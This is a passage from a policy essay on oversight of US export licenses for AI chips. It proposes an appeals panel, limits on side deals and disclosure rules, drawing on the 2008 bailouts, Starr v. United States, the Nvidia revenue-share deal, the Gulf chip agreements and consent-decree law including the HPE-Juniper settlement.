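| 50 | BIS and the panel | BIS hands over the whole file, and the panel appoints an advocate if necessary | The panel reports the delay to the inspector |
| 60 | BIS and any advocate | Submit written arguments | The panel uses the file it has |
| 65 | Panel | Question the parties, if necessary | The panel decides on paper |
| 75 | Panel | Uphold the refusal or return the case, with reasons | The exporter can go to court |
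| 80 | Commerce Secretary | Overrule the panel in writing, if there is reason to | The panel's decision stands |
| 105 | BIS | Make a new decision, if the panel returned the case | The exporter can ask the panel or court to order one |

Under the present rules, an exporter that uses all the time it is allowed reaches day 90 before its appeal begins. Under the proposed timetable, the same exporter would have the panel's answer by day 75.

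When an exporter treats a missed deadline as a refusal, it has no stated reasons to challenge on appeal, so the panel should order BIS to produce a decision within 10 days.

If BIS denied about 760 applications a year, as in fiscal 2023, and exporters appealed 10 percent of those denials, the panel would receive 76 cases a year. At 10 hours for each of three members and 20 hours for their staff, a case would take 50 hours. The total would be

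76 × 50 = 3,800 hours,

or the work of about two and a half people at 1,500 hours each. If exporters appealed 30 percent, the panel would need between seven and eight.

An appeals panel for AI chips alone would be smaller. Suppose BIS refused half of the 150 high-risk applications in the earlier example and 15 of the 350 standard ones, for a total of 90 refusals. Chip sales are valuable, so perhaps half the exporters would appeal, and the 45 cases would take 2,250 hours. BIS might spend 15 more hours answering each appeal, or 675 hours. If secret evidence were decisive in 15 cases and an advocate spent 40 hours on each, that would add 600 hours.

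These estimates could easily be too low at first. If BIS started refusing applications that it now leaves pending, it might issue hundreds more denials in a year. BIS should therefore start with AI chips, publish the number of appeals, and extend the system to other goods once the panel can keep up.

### Protecting secrets and smaller exporters

The most serious objection to giving reasons is that they could reveal intelligence. A foreign government might learn from a refusal letter that US officials know about a front company, even if the letter doesn't name a source. It could also apply through several fake buyers and compare the responses to learn which of them BIS could identify as fake.

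Even a refusal without reasons reveals something about the underlying intelligence, and a detailed reason reveals more. The agency that supplied the intelligence should therefore write the unclassified summary and choose how specific to be. It could use standard wording, such as "information about the buyer's customers", for many kinds of evidence. In the few cases where even that might reveal too much, BIS should be able to cite only the criterion, while the panel and the advocate see the rest.

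Officials could abuse this option to avoid explaining themselves. BIS should report how often it gives no summary, and the panel should be able to request a summary after reading the file. If BIS withheld summaries in 80 percent of refusals and the panel thought most of those cases could have had one, Congress would know that officials were withholding them out of habit.

Appeals also favor large companies, which can pay lawyers and wait longer for a decision, but the current system favors them even more because they are more likely to know someone who can call the Under Secretary. A written appeal with a standard form and no fee would be much easier for a small cloud company or a university to use. About half of taxpayers in the IRS's collection appeals represent themselves, although a chip case would often be more technical.

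An ombudsman could help exporters that don't have lawyers. The IRS's National Taxpayer Advocate investigates complaints and argues for taxpayers it thinks the agency has treated unfairly. In 2015, about 78 percent of the taxpayers who used the service got some form of relief. The figure doesn't show how many would have succeeded without help, but a similar office at BIS could at least explain a refusal and help an exporter write a reply. The panel could also publish short versions of its decisions, with the companies' identities removed, so that small exporters could learn from appeals that larger ones had paid for.

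Even a large chipmaker may hesitate to appeal if the same officials will decide its next ten applications. An inspector could look for retaliation by comparing BIS's processing times and refusal rates for a company's applications before and after an appeal. With only a few applications, the comparison would prove little, so the inspector would also need to read the files, including any message from a senior official asking for another look at the company.

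## Limiting payments and side deals

A company that doesn't want to appeal can instead offer to pay the government, invest in American factories or accept extra security checks, and officials might ask for these things themselves. This is regulation by deal, in which the government negotiates with individual firms or states instead of writing general rules. Legal scholars have studied it most closely in the American response to the 2008 financial crisis.

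### Deals at the edge of the law

In March 2008 the investment bank Bear Stearns suddenly ran short of cash. Regulators provided a $29 billion guarantee so that JPMorgan Chase would buy it, according to *Governmental Intervention in an Economic Crisis* (Rasmussen and Skeel, 2016). In September they let another investment bank, Lehman Brothers, go bankrupt, and a day later they offered $85 billion to the insurer AIG.

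Steven Davidoff and David Zaring named this approach in *Regulation by Deal* (2009). In their abstract, which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Davidoff & Zaring on the government's response to the financial crisis*, they describe officials who used contracts to avoid some legal constraints and cared more about closing the latest deal than about consistency. But they conclude that the government stretched the law without truly breaking it.

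Officials usually first looked for a statute that could arguably support the deal. They then negotiated in private and announced the terms once the firm had agreed, so nobody else could object beforehand. Some of the statutes were a poor fit. For example, the Treasury used a fund set up in 1934 for currency operations to guarantee a class of domestic assets, reasoning that an economic collapse would affect the dollar, according to Law & Liberty's *The Adhoc-racy and the Rule of Law in the 2008 Financial Crisis*.

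Posner and Vermeule, in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, argue that politics constrained officials in the 2008 financial crisis far more than the law did. They say legislators and judges in a crisis have too little information and time to do anything but hand power to the executive. Congress approved $700 billion for the Treasury to buy troubled assets, with limited court review and overseers who couldn't compel anything. The Treasury instead bought shares in banks. It also used the money to rescue carmakers after the White House failed to get a rescue bill through Congress.

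Lehman is the main counterexample, since officials said they couldn't legally lend to a firm without enough collateral. Scholars disagree about whether the law determined that decision. Even Wallach's *When We Fought the Law, and the Law…Went Quietly*, which argues that the law did matter for Lehman, found that officials repeatedly pushed it aside afterwards.

The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Officials needed to cite a statute, but a loose one was enough. An official bargaining over chips has an easier task, because ECRA already gives the Commerce Department broad power to refuse a license and keeps most challenges out of court.

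### Starr v. United States

On September 16, 2008, AIG was about to run out of money. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York offered to lend it up to $85 billion at 12 percent interest, while other troubled firms were borrowing at about 3.5 percent. To get the loan, AIG also had to replace its chief executive and give the government 79.9 percent of its shares, which the government could keep after AIG repaid it. All but one of AIG's directors voted to accept, since the alternative was bankruptcy.

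Starr International, a large AIG shareholder controlled by the insurer's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued in 2011 for more than $40 billion. Nearly 275,000 other shareholders joined the case. After a 37-day trial, Wheeler (2015) ruled in *Starr International Company, Inc v. USA* that taking the shares was an "illegal exaction", a taking of property by the government without legal authority. The Federal Reserve Act let the bank make emergency loans and charge interest, but it didn't mention taking ownership of the borrower. Wheeler held that this was a separate act, which the bank's power to do whatever was necessary for lending didn't cover.

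The government replied that AIG had agreed. Wheeler rejected this defense because AIG was at the government's mercy. He also quoted an email from the day after the rescue, in which one of the New York Fed's outside lawyers wrote that the government was "on thin ice and they know it". The shareholders got this kind of evidence only because the government had waived its right to keep legal advice secret.

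The shareholders still won no damages. Without the loan, AIG would have gone bankrupt and their shares would probably have been worthless, so Wheeler put their loss at zero. He called this troubling because it meant that a government rescuing a company could impose almost any terms without paying damages. Brookings' *Starr v. United States ruling favors legality over expediency* predicted that a penalty of $0 would not deter officials.

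Two years later the shareholders lost the finding of illegality too. In *Starr International Company v. US*, Prost (2017) held for the appeals court that any claim belonged to AIG, not its shareholders, because AIG had issued new shares. The court therefore vacated Wheeler's ruling without deciding whether he was right about the law. AIG's own directors had unanimously refused to sue in January 2013, after the government sold its last shares. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 26, 2018, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*.

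The government had a reasonable defense of the terms. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2018) pointed out that private banks had drafted a rescue loan with the same 79.9 percent stake before deciding that AIG was too risky. The government wanted to compensate taxpayers for the risk, discourage other firms from seeking easy loans and limit the windfall to shareholders. Taxpayers eventually made $22.7 billion on $182.3 billion of assistance. But that profit doesn't make the deal lawful, and no court ever settled whether it was.

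The ruling on standing matters most for chips because the company that accepted a deal usually has the best right to challenge it, but may be benefiting from it or may fear the officials it deals with. After *Starr*, officials faced no ruling that they had broken the law. Rasmussen and Skeel argue that judges should at least identify a breach, even if they award nothing, so that an emergency measure doesn't become normal practice.

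### Political ties and bailout money

Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura, then at the University of Michigan, tested whether connections helped banks get money from the largest bailout program, in which the Treasury bought bank shares. In the 2009 version of their study, a bank was 31 percent more likely to get money if one of its executives sat on the board of a Federal Reserve Bank, and 26 percent more likely if it was based in the district of a House member on a key finance committee. These estimates account for differences in the banks' size and financial condition.

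In the published version, *The Politics of Government Investment* (2012), Duchin and Sosyura found that the government's investments in connected banks performed worse than its other investments. This suggests favoritism, because if officials had chosen connected banks only because they could more easily tell which ones were sound, those investments would more likely have performed better.

Congress and the Treasury added several safeguards as the program went on:

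- The Treasury published its investment contracts online.
- In January 2009 it restricted lobbyists' contacts with officials about applications, and promised to certify to Congress that it had made each investment on the merits.
- Congress created a special inspector general who could audit the program and investigate crimes.
- The Federal Reserve had to tell Congress within seven days about any emergency loan, including any shares or warrants it received in return.

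The inspector general's office looked for outside influence on bank applications in 2009. It found little sign that inquiries from politicians and others had changed decisions, but recommended that officials keep better records of calls and meetings. It is unclear whether the safeguards would have prevented the pattern that Duchin and Sosyura found, because the Treasury made many of the largest investments in the program's first weeks, before the safeguards were in place. But they imposed little burden, since publishing a signed contract doesn't delay the deal.

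### The 15 percent share

In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from selling certain chips to China. The Financial Times reported that BIS had begun issuing licenses for Nvidia's H20 two days after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump. Trump confirmed the arrangement and said he had first asked for 20 percent in return for approving the sales.

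The government published no contract or regulation setting out the terms. At the end of that month, Nvidia told investors that officials expected 15 percent or more but had not codified the requirement in a regulation. Nobody outside the negotiations could tell whether a third chipmaker would get the same offer.

Section 4815(c) of ECRA bars the government from charging a fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. This ban probably extends to taking a share of later sales, because "in connection with" is a broad phrase and Trump described the payment as something he wanted in return for approval. The government could argue that the section bans only application fees and that a share of sales is a price for exporting. That reading is possible but weak, since it would let BIS charge hundreds of millions of dollars to approve an application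 while barring even a small fee for considering it.

The Constitution also forbids Congress to tax "Articles exported from any State". The government can charge exporters for a service, but the charge has to match the service. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a harbor charge of only 0.125 percent of the value of exported cargo, because cargo value is a poor measure of how much an exporter uses a port.

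The chip payment is much harder to defend as a charge for a service. If a difficult application takes BIS's officers 60 hours at $100 an hour, reviewing it costs $6,000. On sales of $1 billion, the government's share would be

0.15 × $1 billion = $150 million,

or 25,000 times the cost of the review.

The government's best defense is that the companies agreed to pay. Wheeler ruled in *Starr* that agreement doesn't excuse an illegal exaction, citing an 1884 Supreme Court case about a company that had to pay or close. But Nvidia risked losing only one market, and Wheeler's ruling no longer has any legal force.

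A company that paid would still have a stronger case than AIG's shareholders, because the claim would be its own and its loss would be the money it paid. The government might reply that keeping 85 percent of the revenue was better than earning none, which is roughly the argument that spared it damages in *Starr*. The greater obstacle is that Nvidia and AMD would have to sue the government that decides their next applications. A rival that never got an offer would struggle to show that it had a right to sue.

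### The 25 percent tariff

For sales of the more powerful H200, the government's share rose to 25 percent, and the administration took more care over the legal basis. In January 2026, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets presidents restrict imports that threaten national security.

Because BIS's January 2026 rule sends China-bound chips through the United States for testing, importers have to pay this tariff on them. Trump exempted chips for American data centers and several other domestic uses. Importers can normally recover most of a tariff when they re-export the goods, but they can't recover this one. The tariff therefore falls mainly on chips passing through the country.

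Collecting the money as an import tax avoids the most obvious legal problems. The Constitution allows taxes on imports, and the charge looks less like a licensing fee because customs officers collect it at the border whether or not BIS later grants a license. The published terms also apply to any company whose chips meet the technical definition.

An opponent would ask a court to look at how the arrangement works in practice. The government requires the chips to enter the United States, then taxes them because they are leaving again, while similar chips that stay for exempt uses aren't taxed. It is also hard to see how chips that spend a few weeks in a Texas laboratory threaten national security as imports. But courts usually defer to presidents on Section 232, so the government would have a better chance of defending this tariff than the 15 percent share. An importer could bring the challenge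 in the Court of International Trade, because ECRA's exemption from court review covers export licensing, not tariffs.

Even if the tariff is lawful, it gives the government a financial reason to approve sales. The government would collect $2.5 billion on chips with an import value of $10 billion. An official who worries that the Chinese military will use the chips then has to overcome both the exporter's objections and the government's interest in the revenue. The payment does not reduce the danger, because it does not change what the chips can do.

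The tariff also shows how a one-off bargain becomes policy. Cunningham and Zaring observed in *The Three or Four Approaches to Financial Regulation* that the 2008 deals had quickly become a new regulatory system, improvised and largely unreviewable. In five months, a private agreement on chip exports at 15 percent became a published tariff at 25 percent, and the next negotiation will probably start from that tariff.

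### The agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

Deals with foreign governments combine security conditions with financial ones. In May 2025, Trump visited Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and announced large technology agreements with both. Nvidia said it would sell an initial 18,000 advanced chips to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. In Abu Dhabi, the US and UAE governments announced a data center campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, which the Emirati company G42 would build.

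Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. According to the White House, the UAE promised to prevent diversion of the chips and to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

The promise to prevent diversion serves the purpose of export controls, since American officials had worried for years about G42's ties to Chinese companies, including Huawei. The investment promise is harder to justify, because a data center in Texas may strengthen the American AI industry but doesn't make a chip in Abu Dhabi less likely to reach China.

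The agreements didn't replace licensing. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. In July 2026, the United States changed the UAE's status under its export controls. A country's status applies to every exporter that sells there, so changing it is fairer to competing suppliers than granting a license that one of them negotiated. But the change can affect far more chips than a single license, so the public has a greater need to know what the other government gave in return.

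The UAE agreement has attracted more suspicion because of Emirati investments in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company founded by members of the Trump family and the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs both G42 and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

Two weeks before the chip agreement, World Liberty announced that MGX would use its digital dollar, USD1, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. World Liberty could invest the dollars backing those coins and keep the interest. At 4 percent, it would earn $80 million a year for as long as the coins stayed in circulation.

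In January 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that four days before Trump's inauguration, a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty for $500 million. It also reported that $187 million of the first payment went to Trump family entities.

Democrats in Congress, including Elizabeth Warren, have suggested that the money helped the UAE get its chips. In September 2025, The New York Times examined the Binance investment and the chip agreement and found no evidence that either was explicitly offered in return for the other.

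The White House has said Trump's assets are in a trust managed by his children and there is no conflict of interest. Trump has said he didn't know about the stake purchase. World Liberty has denied any connection with chip policy and said neither Trump nor Witkoff was involved in the sale.

The timing is a good reason to investigate but doesn't prove a trade. The chip agreement also has an ordinary explanation, since American companies wanted the sales and the administration wanted the Gulf states to build on American technology. An inspector would need to see who proposed each term, what the security agencies recommended and whether anyone changed a recommendation after contact with the investors. A rule against payments to the government wouldn't cover this case because the reported money went to a private company, which is a matter for conflict-of-interest law.

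### When a deal is better than a rule

Deals have three advantages. They can be fast. AIG's directors accepted the rescue the same day the Federal Reserve approved it. Deals can also be tailored to one buyer's risks, such as a data center's ties to a supplier or customer that worries the government. And they give officials leverage, because a foreign company that badly wants chips may agree to remove Chinese equipment or admit inspectors, which US law alone couldn't make it do.

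Davidoff Solomon and Zaring (2018), in *Transactional Administration*, accept that deals are unavoidable in a financial crisis, when a delay of days can be disastrous. They are much more skeptical of deals in ordinary times, which they think serve mainly to avoid the usual process. They recommend that the government publish its contracts, take its time, show its legal authority and treat similar companies alike.

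Speed is a weaker argument for chip deals than it was for bank rescues. A contract can spare most agencies months of public consultation, but BIS is already exempt from consultation requirements. If officials have decided what security terms they want from one data center, they could publish the same terms for similar ones within days.

Leverage is a better argument, but it depends on officials being free to ask for different things. Because that freedom is useful in bargaining over inspections but dangerous in bargaining over money, the simplest way to keep the benefit is to let officials negotiate only about security.

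### Five tests for a condition

A condition on a chip license should serve a purpose in the statute, appear on a published list, be disclosed when BIS uses it, be available to similar applicants and have an end date. Few of the conditions the government has used so far would pass all five tests.

| Condition | Serves the statute's purpose | On a published list | Disclosed | Open to similar applicants | End date |
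|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US laboratory tests for chips going to China | Yes, by checking what is shipped | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 15 percent revenue share | No | No | In part, by the President and the companies | No sign of it | None announced |
| 25 percent tariff | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| UAE promise to prevent diversion | Yes | No | In outline | Unclear | None announced |
| UAE investment in US data centers | Doubtful | No | In outline | Unclear | None announced |

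To apply the purpose test, an official should write one sentence explaining how the condition reduces a risk that would otherwise justify refusing the license. A requirement that the buyer let inspectors count the chips every quarter passes easily, but a requirement that the buyer invest $10 billion in Ohio does not. Payments to the government, to an official or to any business connected with an official should fail automatically, however useful the money would be.

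The published list could include physical security, inspections, customer screening, limits on remote access and reports on where the chips are. BIS would only have to write it once and update it occasionally. Officials could still choose the details for each buyer, such as the number of inspections.

Licensing officials will sometimes need a condition that is not on the list. They should be able to use it immediately if they report it to Congress within seven days, the deadline Congress set in 2008 for reporting emergency loans. BIS should then add the condition to the list within 90 days or drop it. This would not delay the sale and would take perhaps a few hours of work afterwards.

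Disclosure would also require few new procedures. BIS must already report some applications to Congress, naming the applicant and describing the item, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile. It could add to these reports every condition and anything of value that the applicant or the buyer's government had promised. The public version could leave out security details that would help a smuggler but should always include money and investments.

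Equal treatment allows for different terms, since a data center with Chinese customers needs stricter ones than a hospital. But a company should be able to ask for any condition that BIS has accepted from a competitor selling similar chips to a similar buyer, and BIS should have to give a reason if it refuses. Answering a request might take an officer a few hours. This rule would make a private favor less valuable, because a rival could ask for the same terms.

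Conditions on chip export licenses should have an end date because hurried deals are hard to leave. The US government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, and ten years later Davidoff Solomon and Zaring described its investment as impossible to exit. Each condition should expire after two years unless an official signs a renewal explaining why the risk remains. The license itself should stay in force during a short review, so that officials can't use the expiry date to demand something new.

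These tests work only if someone enforces them. BIS could put important conditions into a court-supervised settlement, but for most licenses an inspector would have to compare the signed conditions with the list and ask about any that weren't on it.

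## What consent decrees teach about negotiated conditions

A consent decree is the usual form of court-supervised settlement. The government sues a company, the two sides negotiate terms, and they ask a judge to issue those terms as a court order. If the company violates a term, the judge can punish it for contempt without a new lawsuit. A monitor may report on compliance. Anyone who wants to change the terms has to ask the judge, and the decree ends on a fixed date or when the judge decides it has achieved its purpose.

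A private settlement is only a contract, so the parties can keep it secret and change it whenever they both agree. If one of them breaks it, the other usually has to sue. The 15 percent revenue share on chip sales to China was closer to a private settlement than to a consent decree, since the government never published the terms.

### The ITT settlement

A consent decree is no protection if the judge signs whatever the government submits. In 1971 the Justice Department settled its antitrust case over the conglomerate ITT's purchase of the Hartford Fire Insurance Company. ITT kept Hartford and agreed to sell several smaller businesses. In 1972, senators heard accusations that ITT had offered to help pay for that year's Republican convention in return for the settlement, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final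 Judgment* (2026).

A White House tape later showed that in April 1971 President Nixon had ordered Richard Kleindienst, the deputy attorney general, to drop an appeal in another ITT case. Nixon soon backed down. Kleindienst told the Senate that the White House hadn't interfered, and in 1974 he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor for not testifying fully. The tape proves that Nixon applied political pressure, but nobody proved that the convention money bought the settlement.

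Congress responded in 1974 with the Tunney Act, named after Senator John Tunney. It applies when the Justice Department proposes a consent decree in a civil antitrust case:

1. The department files the proposed decree with the court and publishes it at least 60 days before it takes effect.
2. It also publishes a competitive impact statement, which explains the case, the terms, their likely effects and the alternatives it considered.
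3. The public has 60 days to comment, and the department must publish a response.
4. The company lists its contacts with federal officials about the settlement. It can leave out conversations that its lawyers in the case had alone with the Justice Department.
5. The judge decides whether the decree is in the public interest, and can hear witnesses or let outsiders take part.

The judge's power turned out to be narrow. In 1995 Judge Stanley Sporkin refused to approve a decree on Microsoft's software licensing, partly because it ignored other practices he thought were harmful. In *United States v. Microsoft*, the D.C. Circuit reversed that decision and gave the case to another judge. It held that a judge can't reject a decree for failing to address claims the government chose not to bring, and should defer to the government unless the decree makes a mockery of judicial power. Congress amended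 the Act in 2004 to make clear that judges can reject a decree even if it doesn't make a mockery of judicial power.

### The HPE-Juniper settlement

In January 2025 the Justice Department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) from buying Juniper Networks for $14 billion. The two companies were the second- and third-largest American suppliers of wireless networks for large organizations, and with the market leader, Cisco, they controlled more than 70 percent of the market.

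HPE hired three well-connected advisers that month. William Levi had recommended candidates for senior Justice Department jobs after the 2024 election, probably including the two officials who later took over the settlement. Mike Davis was a longtime friend of Gail Slater, the new head of the Antitrust Division. Arthur Schwartz reportedly had ties to the Vice President.

HPE offered to license some of Juniper's software to a competitor and to invest more than $70 billion in the United States. The Antitrust Division considered the license inadequate and wanted the merged company to sell Juniper's wireless business. Roger Alford, one of Slater's deputies, testified secondhand about a phone call in which, Slater told him, Davis had threatened to destroy her job if she didn't approve the settlement.

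In June, HPE bypassed the division and appealed to two senior officials, Chad Mizelle and Stanley Woodward. HPE says it did so because the division kept changing its position and wasn't taking the merger's national security benefits seriously. Less than two weeks before the trial was due, HPE settled, agreeing to license the software and sell Instant On, which had about 0.1 percent of the market by one expert's estimate. The investment promise didn't appear in the final text. A month later, the department fired Alford and another deputy, William Rinner, for what it called insubordination.

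Twelve states and the District of Columbia asked to join the Tunney Act review. At a hearing before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025), Colorado's lawyer compared the case to the Nixon era. Judge P. Casey Pitts let the states join, and they spent almost three months collecting documents and testimony.

The states uncovered two violations of the Act. HPE's list of contacts had left out Schwartz's conversations with Justice Department officials, as well as meetings with senior CIA and Defense Department officials. The Justice Department had told the public that its only alternative was a trial, although it had also considered a larger sale, a promise not to raise prices and the investment plan. The states also learned that HPE had sent the department a draft of the impact statement. Rinner testified that officials changed little in it except to remove the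 price promise.

Pitts approved the settlement anyway on August 12, 2026. He found the violations harmless because the states had exposed them, and he held that he couldn't reject a decree solely because of how the parties had reached it. The merged company would have about 27 percent of the market, below the 30 percent at which courts generally presume a merger illegal, so the government might have lost at trial. If he had refused, the department could have dropped the case and let the merger proceed without conditions.

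California Attorney General Rob Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement in Response to Court Approval* (2026) that the court had approved the settlement "under duress". Pitts's reasoning comes close to that, though he didn't use those words. The Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026) reported that legal experts were asking whether the Act still had any effect. It seems to have had some, because it gave the states a proceeding to join, and they put the lobbying on the public record. But the required disclosures failed, and the truth came out only because someone outside the deal had the power to question witnesses.

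The review took 411 days from the filing of the settlement, partly because of a government shutdown, and HPE kept integrating Juniper during that time. In January, Pitts declined to stop the integration, saying nobody had shown irreparable harm to competition, according to Bloomberg Law's *HPE-Juniper Integration Allowed as Judge Reviews Settlement* (2026). No one appears to have appealed, though the states can still bring their own case against the merger.

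A judge reviewing the conditions on a chip license would have the same problem as Pitts. If the judge struck down weak conditions, BIS could issue the license with none, so the judge would need the power to hold up the license itself.

### Changing and ending a decree

In 1979, Boston officials agreed to a consent decree that required them to build a new jail with single cells. Ten years later the jail population had outgrown the plans, and the sheriff asked to put two people in some cells. The lower courts refused, relying on a 1932 case that allowed changes only to prevent a "grievous wrong". In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), the Supreme Court replaced this with an easier test. A party that wants a change must show that the facts or the law have changed significantly, and that the proposed change fits the new circumstances. It usually can't rely on something it expected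 when it signed.

*Horne v. Flores* (2009) made it easier to end court orders against state and local governments. The case concerned orders about teaching English to students in Nogales, Arizona, rather than a consent decree. The Supreme Court held that a judge should ask whether the state was still breaking federal law. If the state had found another way to comply with the law, the orders should end, even if the state had never done exactly what they required.

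The majority in *Horne* also worried about officials who agree to a decree because they like its policy and want to bind their successors. The law professor Michael McConnell had made this argument in *Why Hold Elections?* (1987). A settlement would be worth little if the next government could ignore it, but officials about to leave office can promise a great deal without bearing the consequences themselves.

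Decrees can also hurt people who had no part in the negotiations. In *Martin v. Wilks* (1989), the Supreme Court let white firefighters in Birmingham, Alabama, challenge promotions made under decrees they hadn't been parties to. Congress restricted such challenges two years later, partly because settlements can't reliably resolve disputes if anyone can reopen them.

Like a consent decree, a ten-year promise of chips to a foreign data center could constrain a later president who distrusted the buyer, and competing chipmakers would have no say in it. BIS can revoke a license, so the promise would bind the president less tightly than a decree, but breaking it could damage relations with a government that had invested billions in return.

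### Settlements that no judge reviews

Export cases often end with even less oversight. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file charges and promise to drop them later if the company pays a penalty and follows the agreement's terms. Fokker Services, a Dutch aerospace company, signed one after disclosing that it had violated US law by sending aircraft parts to Iran, Sudan and Burma. A district judge rejected the agreement as too lenient. In *United States v. Fokker Services* (2016), the D.C. Circuit overruled him, holding that judges can't reject such an agreement on the grounds that they disagree with the prosecutors' charging decisions.

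If prosecutors file no charges, a judge has nothing to approve. The German company Bosch avoided prosecution by cooperating and agreeing to pay $36 million over exports to Huawei, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*.

BIS settles its civil cases itself. One of its officials signs the order, and the company gives up its right to contest it. In July 2025 Cadence, which makes software and hardware for designing chips, agreed to pay BIS $95 million over sales to a Chinese military university. Cadence also pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case, and that plea needed a judge's approval.

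The Applied Materials settlement of February 2026 was larger. In September 2020, BIS had sent the company an "is informed" letter requiring a license to sell certain chipmaking equipment to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) quotes a manager who told employees the next day to "go into hyper drive" on a plan to finish the machines in South Korea. The company then shipped equipment to SMIC from there without licenses. BIS counted 56 violations, including two attempts, and set the penalty at twice the value of the equipment:

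2 × $126,250,150 = $252,500,300.

Applied Materials' $252 million penalty was the legal maximum, so the company can't have bargained down the amount. The company must also audit its compliance program and certify the results to BIS each year. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) describes two internal audits, which are a weaker check than an outside monitor.

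BIS (2026) published the order, the settlement agreement and the proposed charges. BIS therefore publishes the terms it sets for a company that breaks the rules, but usually not the conditions a company negotiates on a license. It doesn't invite public comments on its settlements, however, and companies don't have to list their lobbying contacts.

That omission matters because the companies that settle also apply for licenses. Applied Materials has applied to BIS for more than 1,100. There is no sign that it traded settlement terms for licenses, but an official could easily hint that a generous settlement would help a company's pending applications. The threat of a penalty is also growing. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) say that penalties in export control cases have risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration, and CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets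 Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) notes that pending legislation could raise fines further. Any list of contacts about a settlement should therefore include conversations about the company's licenses, and vice versa.

### What would work for a chip license

Most features of a consent decree would delay a chip sale very little. The exceptions are the judge's approval and a long comment period before the terms take effect.

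| Feature of a decree | Version for a chip agreement | Delay to the first shipment |
|---|---|---|
| Published terms | BIS posts the signed agreement within two days, without sensitive security details | None |
| Impact statement | BIS writes two pages on the risk, the conditions and the alternatives | About a day |
| List of contacts | The company and BIS each list every contact, including those by lawyers | A few hours |
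| 60 days of comments | 20 days of comments after signing, and 10 for BIS to answer | None for most buyers, up to 30 days for those in arms-embargoed countries |
| Judge's approval | Leave it out | Could be a year or more |
| Monitor | BIS chooses an outside auditor, and the seller pays | None |
| Fixed term | Conditions expire after two years unless BIS renews them with reasons | None |
| Test for changes | BIS can tighten conditions at once, but needs changed facts to loosen them | None |

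Two separate lists of contacts would make an omission like HPE's easier to catch, because an inspector could compare them. The Tunney Act's exception for lawyers shouldn't carry over, because a company could then have its lawyer make the sensitive calls.

*Rufo* applies the same test to whoever wants a change, but chip controls need a test that is stricter for loosening a condition than for tightening one. BIS has to be able to stop shipments the same day, but loosening a condition is rarely urgent. Loosening is also the easiest way to do a company a favor after public attention has moved on. GAO found that BIS had removed conditions from licenses after the other departments had agreed to them. To loosen a condition, BIS would have to publish what had changed since it signed the agreement.

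Ordinary licenses don't need any of this. BIS could reserve public orders for sales equivalent to more than 10,000 H200s and for any agreement with a condition that isn't on its published list. If BIS issued 25 of these orders a year and each took 40 hours, they would take 1,000 hours, or two-thirds of one officer's year.

### A model order

Suppose that Alder, the hypothetical chipmaker whose sale to Shanghai BIS refused, applies again. The buyer has dropped the university with defense contracts and agreed to check who owns its other customers. BIS has also cleared up its concern about the customer that seemed to work for the Chinese military. The public order could read as follows:

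1. Alder may sell the buyer 180,000 A2 chips over the next two years.
2. The buyer will identify the owners of every customer and refuse anyone with military ties. This reduces the risk that the Chinese military will use the chips remotely.
3. An auditor chosen by BIS and paid by Alder will count the chips and check the customer records every three months.
4. BIS considered refusing the sale or allowing only 50,000 chips. It chose this option because the auditor can check all of the buyer's data centers.
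5. Alder and BIS have each attached a list of their contacts about this sale, including contacts with other agencies and the White House.
6. Alder and the buyer have made no other promises to the US government, its officials or any business connected with them.
7. The public has 20 days to comment, and BIS will publish its answer by day 30. Alder may not ship any chips before then. If BIS misses that date, the order stands.
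8. BIS can halt shipments immediately if the buyer breaks a condition. It can loosen a condition only after publishing the facts that have changed.
9. The conditions expire after two years unless a named official signs a renewal and gives reasons.

The seventh term would not delay Alder's deliveries, since its customers already wait 20 weeks. A company with chips in a warehouse could be delayed by up to 30 days. Shipments to buyers outside arms-embargoed countries could start at once. A seller that delivered evenly over a year would have shipped about 8 percent of the order by the time BIS answered the comments.

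Competitors would probably send many of the comments. Some would have useful information about the buyer, but others would only want to delay the sale, just as American steelmakers could delay sales by objecting to tariff exclusions. Because the date is fixed, they can't gain extra time by filing a long comment.

The sixth term is there because of HPE's investment plan. Critics suspected a side deal, and HPE didn't tell the court plainly that there was none until after the states had joined the review. Alder would have to state that it had no side deal on the day it signed. If Alder knew the statement was false, BIS could revoke the license and fine the company.

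## Checking approvals that nobody appeals

Someone has to check approvals without waiting for a complaint, because appeals come from disappointed exporters. A company that gets a license it shouldn't have won't complain, nor will its customer, and competitors rarely know that the license exists. A bad approval mainly hurts the public, who can't see the file. BIS denied only 2 percent of applications in fiscal 2023, so even if every refused exporter had appealed, no independent reviewer would have looked at the other 98 percent.

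### The H200 licenses

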